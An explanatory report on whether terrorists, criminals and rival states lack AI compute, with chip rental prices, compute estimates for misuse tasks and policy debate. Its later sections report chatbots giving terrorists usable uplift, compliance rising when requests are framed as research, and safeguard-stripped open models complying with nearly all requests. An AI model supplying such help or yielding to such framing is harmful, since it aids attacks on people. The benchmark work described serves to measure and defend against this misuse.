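# Which potential misusers of AI and which rival states are short of computing power

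## What does it mean to be short of compute?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips called GPUs (graphics processing units). Several governments run public compute programmes that give researchers or firms free or subsidised time on these chips, because universities and young companies cannot spend as much as the large AI developers. Critics fear that this time will also go to people who mean harm: terrorist groups, criminals, or the firms and states that the US government is trying to keep away from advanced chips. That fear makes sense only if such people lack compute now and would get further with more of it. People can be short of compute in several ways, and a free allocation fixes only some of them.

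### Training, running and renting

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to calculate a reply. The developer finds those numbers by pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The model predicts pieces of text from an enormous collection, and after each batch the software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Pretraining a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, linked by fast cables because they must keep exchanging results.

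Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected data, such as a few thousand good answers to legal questions. It uses a small fraction of the compute that pretraining does, and a handful of chips can often do it in hours or days. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. A service with millions of users needs many chips for inference, but one user asking questions occupies a chip for only seconds at a time.

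Some developers keep their models' parameters on their own servers and charge for answers by the token, a fragment of a word. Others publish the parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can download such an open-weight model, run it and alter it by fine-tuning. They don't have to repeat the pretraining, which needed thousands of chips and which someone else has already paid for.

Users don't have to own the hardware, because cloud companies rent out chips in their data centres over a network. Export lawyers call this remote access. The companies usually charge by the GPU-hour, which is one chip used for one hour, so 100 GPU-hours could be ten chips for ten hours or one chip for 100 hours.

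Researchers and regulators tend to describe training runs in another unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Converting between the two takes one line. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that remains a workhorse of the rental market, can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second at most in the number format common in training. Real jobs fall well short of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and 40% is a reasonable figure for the share they achieve. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

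10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour

A job of 100 GPU-hours therefore comes to about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. A pretraining run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 7 million GPU-hours, or more than 3,000 H100s running continuously for three months. The pretraining run takes about 70,000 times as much compute, so whether an actor has enough depends on which job it wants to run.

### When compute is the binding constraint

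A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits what an actor can do, so that more of it, and of nothing else, would change the result. A simple model makes the idea exact. Suppose an undertaking needs compute, skill, materials, data and, if it is a crime, access to victims, all in fixed proportions. For each input, divide what the actor has by what the whole job requires. The smallest of these ratios sets the result:

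result = min(compute ratio, skill ratio, materials ratio, data ratio, access ratio)

with a ceiling of 1, the finished job. Economists know this as a Leontief production function. A baker with flour for ten loaves and yeast for two bakes two loaves, and a gift of flour does not make a third.

Suppose an actor has $5,000 and a task that needs 100 GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, the actor can buy about 1,670 GPU-hours, so the compute ratio is nearly 17. If the actor has half the skill the task demands and plenty of everything else, the result is 0.5. If a public programme then adds 1,000 free GPU-hours, the compute ratio rises to nearly 27 but the result stays at 0.5.

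If the task instead needs 10,000 GPU-hours and nothing else changes, the same $5,000 covers a sixth of them. The compute ratio drops to 0.17, and compute becomes the binding constraint. The 1,000 free hours now raise the result to 0.27. More free hours keep helping until the grant reaches about 3,330. The actor then has half the compute it needs and skill is the binding constraint again, so additional hours don't improve the result.

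The model leaves out three things. First, free compute saves money. An actor who would have paid $300 for those 100 GPU-hours can spend the $300 on whatever it really lacks, so a grant can help a little even when compute is not the limiting input, though by no more than the bill it replaces. The saving is trivial for a small task, but it may allow a company with a large computing bill to hire. Second, inputs can partly replace one another. A capable AI model can explain to a novice what only an expert used to know, so inference replaces some of the missing skill. At least for one person asking questions, how far that goes probably depends more on what the AI model can do than on how many hours of it the actor can afford. Third, many harmful projects, such as building a device, achieve nothing unless they are completed, so extra compute changes their outcome only if every other ratio has already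 reached 1.

### What a chip cost in late 2026

Renting an H100 costs roughly $3 an hour, although the market has no single price. In EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the median advertised rate in a sample was about 80 cents higher than an index of completed rentals. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracked posted rates at 75 providers and found that in early November the H200, a closely related chip, ranged from $2.09 an hour at a small provider to $13.78 at Microsoft. Some of that gap reflects different equipment around the chip. Customers who let the provider interrupt their jobs pay roughly half the on-demand rate for current chips. When S&P Global Energy began publishing daily chip-rental prices on 1 December, it said one reason was that buyers find offers hard to compare.

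The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, costs roughly two to three times as much as an H100, depending on the measure. The figures below add two more measures. The first is the list prices of one provider, Nebius, from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The second is a late-November reading from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which deserves less weight because the article did not name the index behind it.

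| Date in 2026 | Measure, in dollars per GPU-hour | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Nebius, on demand (Asianet Newsable) | 4.50 | 5.40 | 8.50 |
| 16 October | Completed rentals (EconoTimes) | 2.74 | – | – |
| Early November | Median posted on-demand rate (Sarı) | 3.92 | 4.61 | 7.99 |
| 28 November | Implied rental price (EconoTimes) | 2.95 | 6.88 | 9.52 |

These prices followed a long decline and then a sharp rise. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the H100 at $6.62 in the second half of 2023 and $2.82 in January 2026. Demand from AI agents and from users of open-weight models then outran supply, though most observers had expected prices to keep falling as newer chips arrived. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), one-year contracts for an H100 rose from a low of $1.70 an hour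 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and on-demand capacity sold out. The firm, which researches the chip industry and brokers some rentals, tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers it asked were sold out.

Rents kept rising into the autumn. Asianet Newsable, using data from the price tracker Ornn, reported that they rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200 between January and late October. The B200 figure depends heavily on the starting point. Tunguz (2026), an investor who follows the same tracker, put the chip at $2.31 in early March and $4.95 about six weeks later, while Digital Citizen put it at just under $5 already in January.

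The shortage eased somewhat in November. The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, in *AI算力市場變天？*, relayed reports that rents on some multi-year contracts had fallen by 30 to 40% within weeks. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that certain startups had rented more computing power than they could use. Prices were still far above the previous year's. The B300, the B200's more powerful successor, had slipped to $7.19 an hour in one index by late November, compared with $4.55 a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026).

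### Ten chips and two thousand

Whether any of this hurts depends on how many hours one buys. Nebius's October increase added 65 cents to the hourly price of an H100. Someone who rents ten of them for ten hours pays $450 where the bill used to be $385. A company that keeps 2,000 of them running all year uses 17.5 million GPU-hours, and the same 65 cents costs it an extra $11.4 million. (A customer of that size would negotiate a rate below the list price, but contract rates went up as well.)

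At the new price, the $5,000 in the worked example buys about 1,110 GPU-hours, still eleven times what the 100-hour task needs. The hourly rate would have to pass $50, more than twelve times the November median, before $5,000 was too little for the task. A small renter is more likely to notice a shortage of available GPUs. Sarı could confirm only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings as available on 5 November, though many of the others gave no stock status. Cheaper cards were easier to find. The RTX 4090, a chip made for gaming computers, rented for 48 cents an hour, and sellers marked 57% of its listings as available.

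People who only want answers from a model may not have felt the rise in chip rents, because token prices fell sharply during 2026 while rents climbed. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributed the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Four shortages that look alike

A student, a Chinese AI company, an aspiring model developer and a fugitive may all say they cannot get chips, but for different reasons. Ten times the money would solve the student's problem but might not help the fugitive at all.

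Those short of compute usually lack the money to buy it, and growing companies feel this most. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* described firms whose computing bills kept rising even though tokens got cheaper. Chip rents had gone up by 20 to 70% in a year and were pushing the firms into three-year contracts. Free public compute relieves this shortage directly, because a grant of GPU-hours is equivalent to money that the recipient can spend only on compute.

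An actor can also be short of compute because it lacks legal permission to obtain it. Export controls are government rules that require a licence to supply certain goods, here advanced AI chips, to certain countries and companies. In November 2026 the US government extended its licence requirement to shipments to four South-east Asian countries and announced a coming clampdown on data centres that give Chinese firms remote access to chips they may not buy. According to an account in The Business Times, the head of a compute exchange then said that data centres across Asia had spare capacity and were trying to place it with American customers. So the chips existed, and the Chinese customers had been ready to pay. Money was not always enough inside China either. In September, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*, a renter offered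 18% above the top of the usual range for H100 servers and found none. A public programme must obey the same law as a company that rents out compute, so it can relieve this shortage only by mistake, when it fails to see who is behind an application. That mistake could be serious, because the programme would be supplying something the applicant could not lawfully buy at any price.

Developers who want to pretrain a large model can be short of scale. They need thousands of linked chips at once for weeks, and a thousand separate rentals of one chip each cannot replace them. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that in early December Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX both rents out chips and hires them, said rents were rising for large blocks with high-quality networking and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little. The biggest blocks rarely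 reach the open market because AI companies take them on contracts of four or five years, for the equivalent of 24,000 to 48,000 top-end chips or more at a time, according to SemiAnalysis. Public compute helps with this shortage only if the programme owns a large linked machine and lends a big share of it to a single project. An allocation of a few hundred or a few thousand GPU-hours does not help.

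The last shortage is of anonymous compute, which a person can obtain without revealing who they are. Renting normally leaves a record of the payment, the network address, and which machines ran and for how long. Some providers also run know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Someone planning a crime may easily afford 100 GPU-hours but not want their name attached to the rental. A public programme that asks for an institution, a named applicant and a project description would suit that person less well than the commercial market. A programme that opened accounts with only an email address would appeal to them, far more because of the anonymity than because of the $300 saved.

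## How much compute do harmful uses of AI need?

A long conversation with a large AI model takes one top-end chip about a minute. Pretraining a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes about four billion times as much computing. Possible malicious uses of AI fall all along the range between the two. The table lists them roughly in order of cost, at late-2026 rental prices. Most of the figures are published sizes multiplied by published prices, and any of them could easily be off by a factor of three.

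| Task | Chip time (H100 GPU-hours unless noted) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation with a large model | 0.02 | under $1 |
| Two weeks of posts for a network of fake accounts | 1 to 10 | $3 to $30 |
| 150,000 synthetic images | 200 | $600 |
| Fine-tuning a small model | 0.6 to 1,300 | $2 to $4,000 |
| A hundred hacking agents for a week | 3,000 | $10,000 to $90,000 |
| Running a very large open-weight model for a month | 16 H200s or 8 B300s | $40,000 to $80,000 |
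| Training a model of DNA | 70,000 to 1.5 million | $200,000 to $5 million |
| Pretraining a second-tier language model | 860,000 (on B200s) | $7 million |
| Pretraining a frontier model | 7 million to 70 million | $20 million to $210 million |

### Asking for help

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is useful for estimates because its size and price are public. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists it as the largest open-weight model released up to then, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of which are used for each token. Running a model takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter in use. Reading a novel's worth of documents (100,000 tokens) and writing 20,000 tokens of answers therefore takes K3 about 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists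 Moonshot's prices as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, so this work costs 60 cents.

Almost anyone can pay that, so more chips make no difference to harms that begin with getting an answer.

### Ten old chips

Producing fake text, voices and images in bulk takes little more computing power. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated how much by simulating four campaigns based on historical cases. The first is based on a 2015 fraud in which people posing as employees of the networking company Ubiquiti stole more than $46 million; the simulated version sends about ten emails to each of 1,000 staff over two weeks. The second copies a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted some 65,000 messages about the Brexit referendum. The third produces about 100,000 fake nude images of real people, of the kind blackmailers use. The fourth is a phone fraud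 with a cloned voice, in which software has to transcribe what the victim says, compose a reply and speak it within a second or two.

Puri, of the research institute RAND, split each campaign into single steps, such as writing one email or drawing one image. Puri then ran these steps with small open models on a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and measured the number of operations and the data moving in and out of memory. Adding up the steps and dividing by the time available gives the speed a chip would need to keep up with the campaign.

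Nobody knows exactly how long the messages were or how large a model the job requires, so the simulation repeatedly drew such quantities at random from plausible ranges. Puri kept the middle 95% of the results (90%, according to a figure caption). He then multiplied the upper bound by ten to allow for work the simulation left out, such as researching the victims, and divided the lower bound by ten to allow for more efficient software.

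Ten Nvidia V100 GPUs provide more compute than the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri notes that ten would cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay. A single V100, or the chip in a high-end Apple desktop, would cover much of each estimated range.

The result is easy to check for the Twitter network. At the top of Puri's ranges it posts 100,000 messages of 100 tokens, each in response to a prompt of 150 tokens, using a model with 30 billion parameters:

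100,000 × 250 × 2 × 30 billion = 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP

That is about one GPU-hour on an H100, or $3. With the tenfold margin, it is $30. Images need more compute. If an H100 takes five seconds to generate each one, 150,000 images take about 200 GPU-hours.

A government could not set a compute limit low enough to stop these propaganda campaigns without also stopping legitimate work such as biology research. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18 operations, about as much as a large Twitter campaign, and training a recommendation engine takes ten times more than that. Puri also concluded that every ordinary workload needs more compute than every campaign, but the study's figures contradict this at the low end. In the study, a day of transcription in a small call centre takes 10^13 to 10^14 operations, while even the smallest Twitter campaign, 50,000 short posts from a two-billion-parameter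 model, takes about 10^16.

A larger gap, which Puri acknowledges, is that the study covers only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which Puri assumed were good enough for the job. The evidence for this assumption is indirect. In experiments that Puri cites, open models with 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on politics than a human control group, and people spotted fake faces only about 60% of the time. Puri also found, from the scores of more than 5,000 open models, that the number of parameters needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year, though developers can tune models to do well on such tests. The assumption is probably safer now than when Puri chose the models, because several of them date from 2023.

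The simulation also assumes that every input except compute is in place. Its email fraudster already controls the corporate accounts, and the 13,000 Twitter profiles already exist. Of the ratios described in the baker example, Puri calculated only the one for compute, which was far above 1. Whether the campaign succeeds depends on the ratios for the other inputs.

### A model too big for one server

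Puri measured how fast a chip must move data but not how much memory it needs. Memory capacity hardly matters for small models, but it determines what hardware a user needs for the largest open ones.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Each takes up four bits, or half a byte, so together they fill 1.4 terabytes. That doesn't fit in the memory of a standard server with eight H200s, which holds 1.13 terabytes (141 gigabytes per H200). K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many sub-networks called experts. It picks 16 of its 896 experts for each token, using less than 4% of its parameters. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) explains that the amount of calculation depends on the parameters in use, but all the experts must sit in memory because any of them may be needed for the next token.

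The real files are a little larger than the simple sum, at 1.56 terabytes according to Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells access to chips. It recommends about 2 terabytes of memory, because the running conversations also take up space. Two H200 servers have enough. At the median posted rate in early November, their 16 chips cost $74 an hour, or $53,000 a month. At the higher index price in late November, they cost almost $80,000 a month. A single server with eight B300s also works, according to the rental marketplace Vast.ai's page *Kimi K3*, and costs about $58 an hour, or $41,000 a month.

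A misuser could also buy the hardware. A user on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the model, recommended 16 of Nvidia's small DGX Spark desktop machines. Together they would have enough memory, and at the launch price of about $4,000 each they would cost about $64,000. They would be slow, but no rental company would have a record of how the machines were used.

Few people have a reason to run K3 on a rented B300 server. One user running it nonstop through Moonshot's own service, at about 33 tokens a second, pays less than $2 an hour. The rented server is cheaper only for more than 30 such streams at once. The server's attraction for a malicious user is privacy, since nobody at Moonshot sees the questions. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) points out that removing an open model's safeguards also costs little.

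### Fine-tuning, and agents that work for a week

The compute needed for fine-tuning varies widely. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, three times as many as running the model. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of examples therefore takes about 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP, which an H100 can do in about 35 minutes.

Reinforcement learning is more expensive. The model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever worked, so the developer also pays for the failed attempts. *What Broke & Why* discusses doing this with models of 14 to 30 billion parameters on eight H100s, which cost $24 an hour to rent, or about $4,000 a week. The reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek's R1, a far larger model, cost about $294,000, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. That figure assumes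 $2 per GPU-hour. At late-2026 rents of about $3, the same job would cost about $440,000.

A hacking agent is a model that works in a loop, in which it inspects a system, takes a step, reads the result and decides what to try next. There are few figures for how much compute teams of these agents use, so this estimate starts from token prices. Suppose a hundred copies of Moonshot's K3 each write 33 tokens a second continuously for a week. They would produce 2 billion tokens, for which Moonshot would charge $30,000. If they read ten tokens for each one they write, that adds $60,000, though providers usually discount text that an agent reads repeatedly. The same work on rented H100s would take around 3,000 GPU-hours and cost about $10,000, provided the renter kept the chips busy. Real agents spend much of their time waiting for other software, so a real team would probably cost less.

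Ordinary break-ins may need far less compute than this. Uren describes how one hacker of modest skill breached at least 14 companies with two commercial models, and argues that Qwen 3.6, which runs on a user's own hardware, would now do the same job. In October, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An attacker can't get abilities that only the newest models have by renting more chips.

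### Training from scratch

Some biological models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, was among the largest of that year. Its bigger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. At six operations per parameter per letter, that training comes to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.5 million GPU-hours costing nearly $5 million. Repeating the training of the smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion letters, would cost about $210,000. The institute published the parameters of both, so people can use them without repeating the training. Narrower tools can cost even less to train. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* gives the example of models that predict how viral proteins interact with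 their hosts, which could help a weapons programme and don't need much compute to train.

A second-tier general language model costs about as much as the larger Evo 2. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, planned its A.X K2 around 512 B200 chips running for about 70 days, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). That is 860,000 GPU-hours, or $6.9 million at the median posted rate.

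Frontier developers rarely publish their training compute, but Anthropic's chief science officer gave a rough figure on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, counting the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the post as saying that many took "considerably less". One reply to backslashN points out that the very largest models could still have used more, because the ceiling applies only to "most" models.

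A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or 32,000 H100s for three months, and costs about $210 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million. In 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* discussed larger runs of 10^27 FLOP, which an analyst interviewed for the article thought would take at least 200,000 chips.

The final training run is also the smaller part of what a developer spends on compute, because finding a training method that works takes many experiments. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending on compute, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. A newcomer can therefore expect to spend four to ten times the price of the final run, unless somebody else has already done the experiments and described them.

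### Cheaper for everyone

Training costs fall over time, and it is tempting to conclude that a frontier run will one day be within anyone's budget. Heim and Pilz, summarising a paper they wrote with Nicholas Brown, agree with half of that. Their central idea is compute efficiency, which is how much performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute. It improves because hardware gets cheaper and because better algorithms need fewer operations. The operations available per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The operations needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together the two trends give an annual improvement of:

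2^(12/24 + 12/9) ≈ 3.6

Over four years, that is a factor of about 160. Heim and Pilz report a slightly larger fall in the cost of reaching this accuracy, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

As efficiency rises, a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and a fixed budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today and efficiency keeps growing at that rate. In a little over three and a half years, someone with $1 million could train an equally capable model. But a company that still spends $100 million could by then train with 100 times the effective compute of its old model. The small developer would still have one hundredth as much as the company.

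Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and reach everyone else later. How much this delay protects people depends on the harm. A company with better models can find and fix software weaknesses before attackers with weaker models exploit them. But if a certain level of ability is enough to help make a pathogen, someone else having a better model does not protect the victims.

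The argument assumes that everyone benefits equally from new methods and that nobody changes their budget. In practice, the leaders have widened the gap by raising their spending faster than others and keeping some methods secret. Followers can copy proven methods or train on the output of better models, but Epoch AI notes that both mainly help them catch up, not overtake. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that the gap would be twice as long without such borrowing.

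Open weights shorten the delay more than anything else. Someone with a hundredth of the leader's budget would have to wait more than three years if they relied only on efficiency gains to train a comparable model. Downloading an open model avoids the cost of training, and the wait for hacking capabilities has been six or seven months.

Rising chip rents made hardware more expensive for renters in 2026, so they gained from only one half of the access effect, better algorithms. Algorithms improved a great deal, and Kaplan credits them with much of Anthropic's recent progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

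### Chips and uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips with uranium. They argue that states could limit the spread of nuclear weapons by securing uranium, and should now keep chips away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Under their proposal, governments would track high-end chips and stop smuggling. Puri takes close to the opposite view, that restrictions on large amounts of compute leave the public exposed to everything that small amounts can do.

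Much of the disagreement comes from discussing different tasks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that make compute attractive to regulators: training runs can be detected, access to advanced chips can be denied, and operations can be counted. All three hold for 32,000 chips that draw power in one place for three months, but none holds in any useful way for ten second-hand V100s in a spare room or for one hour on a rented H100 among millions of such hours.

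The comparison with uranium also fails once a model has been trained, because every bomb needs its own uranium but a finished model can be copied at almost no cost. Controlling chips can stop someone from making a frontier model, but it can't stop them from downloading one published by a developer with plenty of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that open-weight models increase the risk. They also want governments to protect the parameters of the most advanced models from theft and AI companies to block malicious use.

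So Puri is right about asking a model for help, flooding social media, fraud by email or cloned voice, and fine-tuning a small model. But the case for restricting chips is strong for frontier pretraining and for anything that must run at huge scale, which Puri concedes for mass surveillance and drone swarms. By the estimate above, a hundred hacking agents need about 19 H100s, which hardly anyone would notice. A hundred thousand agents would need about 19,000 H100s and half a billion dollars a year.

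Current thresholds cover even less than this suggests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Only the last line of the table reaches that level. A US order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 required reports on computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish now argues that 10^26 is too high a threshold for regulating large developers and suggests 10^25. The post by backslashN warns that if frontier models need this little compute, the clusters that an international agreement would leave unmonitored may soon be large enough to train dangerous models.

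The hard cases are in the middle of the table, between about $200,000 and $7 million, where "rogue actors" could mean either terrorist groups or small states. Repeating the larger Evo 2 run would take 1,000 H100s for about two months. Few terrorist groups have the money and engineers for that, and a rental company would want to know who the customer was. A small state could find the money, so its access to chips matters much more.

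## Do terrorist groups and lone attackers need more compute?

Terrorists already use AI, mostly through the same chatbots as everyone else. Matthew Livelsberger, who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025, had asked ChatGPT about explosives and the laws on buying materials, according to the police account in MS NOW's *New Year’s incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror*. The Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that Indian investigators allege the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi learned from ChatGPT and YouTube. In Tira, Israel, a 16-year-old allegedly asked ChatGPT about possible attacks before trying to stab a police officer, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1490*. Compute was no obstacle to any of them, and even a long working session with Kimi K3 costs only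 about 60 cents.

The best evidence about an organisation comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the two factions of Nigeria's Boko Haram. They described using AI to support weapons work, plan operations, protect their communications and review missions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich told AFP, in an interview carried by eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that the factions had dedicated AI units and ran training on chatbots.

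These units relied on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The group had money, territory and staff assigned to AI, but it still used commercial chatbots and taught its members how to write prompts. The results were mixed, and eighteen fighters died while practising a manoeuvre that a chatbot had suggested. The former members interviewed, mostly mid-level commanders and specialists, were last active in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, so their accounts describe an earlier generation of AI.

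### What a list of cases can show

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, had recorded more than 30 public cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which AI had acted as an operational assistant, according to its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. A narrower search, described in ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, found at least 11 plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

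Lists like these show which chatbots attackers consult, but not whether the chatbots made a difference, because nobody knows what the same people would have managed with a search engine. AI did not necessarily cause the deaths linked to a case. Some entries also rest on accusations. For example, the AI Incident Database includes a man in France who allegedly discussed an attack on the Louvre and who says he was only curious.

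Trackers probably also miss more attackers who run a model on their own computer than attackers who use commercial chatbots. Chatbot companies keep records that police can obtain, while a private model may leave no trace outside the attacker's computer. Private models could therefore account for a larger share of use than the public cases suggest, but anyone who ran one already had a good enough computer.

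### Same compute, different answers

Tech Against Terrorism built the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark to measure how readily AI models help with terrorist requests. For the pilot, it collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 leading models, using requests based on real terrorist activity. Each request was a single message in English, and the testers did not argue or try again after a refusal. They counted an answer as usable uplift if it went beyond what a web search would easily find.

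About a third of the answers did. (DW gives 32%, based on slightly fewer requests.) The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they refused at first but then supplied the content.

The pilot needed very little computing. If its answers averaged 1,000 tokens, it produced about 2.5 million tokens in total, which would cost less than $40 at Moonshot's price for Kimi K3.

In two comparisons in the pilot, the models' willingness to help changed while compute stayed nearly constant. When the testers presented a request as research without changing its technical content, compliance rose from 17% to 42%, with no increase in compute per token. The pilot also included two open-weight models whose safeguards other people had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Removing safeguards doesn't change a model's size, so the modified copy runs on the same hardware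 as the original.

Model size doesn't explain the ranking either. The two safest entries were Claude, a large commercial model, and Falcon3, an open family whose largest model has only 10 billion parameters.

The pilot covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and a persistent user would probably get more help than someone who sends a single message. But the testers graded only the text and nobody tried to carry out the advice, so the score is a better measure of what a model will write than of what an attacker could do with it.

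Later tests also found models that would help. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that in October, three in five of more than 130 models failed a bigger version of the test. One complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail. The following month, Meyer's (2026) *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had obtained such help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

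Compute can help someone whom every commercial chatbot refuses to help, because they can use it to run an open-weight model without safeguards.

### Would terrorists run their own model?

Terrorism researchers disagree about how much such private models will matter. Sceptics point to the methods terrorists choose. CSIS reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade because they are cheap and reliable. Reliability matters because a device that doesn't work wastes money and embarrasses the group, and testing it gives the police more chances to notice. Broekaert and Clarke, writing about Islamic State, cite political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent groups adopt technologies that are accessible, inexpensive and easy to transport.

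On this view, AI makes terrorists more efficient but doesn't transform what they can do. They can translate propaganda and research targets faster, and write more convincing appeals for money. They still have to persuade people who are mostly uninterested, and somebody still has to carry out the attack. CSIS expects low-level attackers to become modestly more competent, which could still kill people.

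Tech Against Terrorism is more worried. It argues that groups have no need to develop AI of their own, because they can take an open model, strip out its safety features and run it offline where nobody can monitor it. By the sceptics' own criteria that is an attractive tool. The download is free, the model fits on a laptop if it is small enough, and no company can close the account. A preference for cheap and simple technology would then be a reason to expect terrorists to adopt private models. (The organisation does not want open models banned. It wants controls on how people distribute and test them.)

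The evidence from Nigeria supports parts of both arguments. Boko Haram took up AI much faster than the sceptics would have predicted, but used it for conventional fighting and chose the convenience of commercial chatbots over the privacy of running its own model. That choice may change, because open models have improved greatly since 2024 and commercial providers could get better at refusing harmful requests.

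The two sides disagree about how much good advice improves an attack, but neither argument depends on terrorists being short of chips. The sceptics think other things hold terrorists back, and Tech Against Terrorism is worried because a small private model needs so little hardware.

### What a plot costs

Most terrorist plots are cheap, but even these cost far more than the AI help attackers have used so far. Emilie Oftedal, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, studied 40 jihadist cells in Europe and found in 2015 that three-quarters of their plots had cost less than $10,000. The British government's official account of the London bombings of July 2005 put the cost at under £8,000, or about $14,000 at the time. By contrast, the 9/11 Commission estimated that the hijackers spent between $400,000 and $500,000.

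An attack with a knife or a car requires no compute. Suppose a cell with $10,000 does use AI, and runs 20 long sessions with a large model every day for a month. At 60 cents a session, this costs $360, or less than 4% of its budget. If the cell instead rented an H100 GPU at $3 an hour, $10,000 would buy about 3,300 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning a small model can take less than one. At the same price, the September 11 hijackers' budget would have bought at least 130,000 GPU-hours.

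CSIS points out that many extremist organisations need money more urgently than exotic weapons. Free compute would save this cell only $360.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the laboratory

AI might matter most for biological weapons, because far fewer people know how to make one than know how to use a gun. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more money to spend on making one than almost any other group. Estimates of its assets run as high as $1 billion, and its members included many scientists and engineers. In the early 1990s it tried several times to attack people with biological agents, but no deaths are known to have resulted. CSIS says the cult achieved "limited weaponization". Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used a chemical weapon and killed 13 people.

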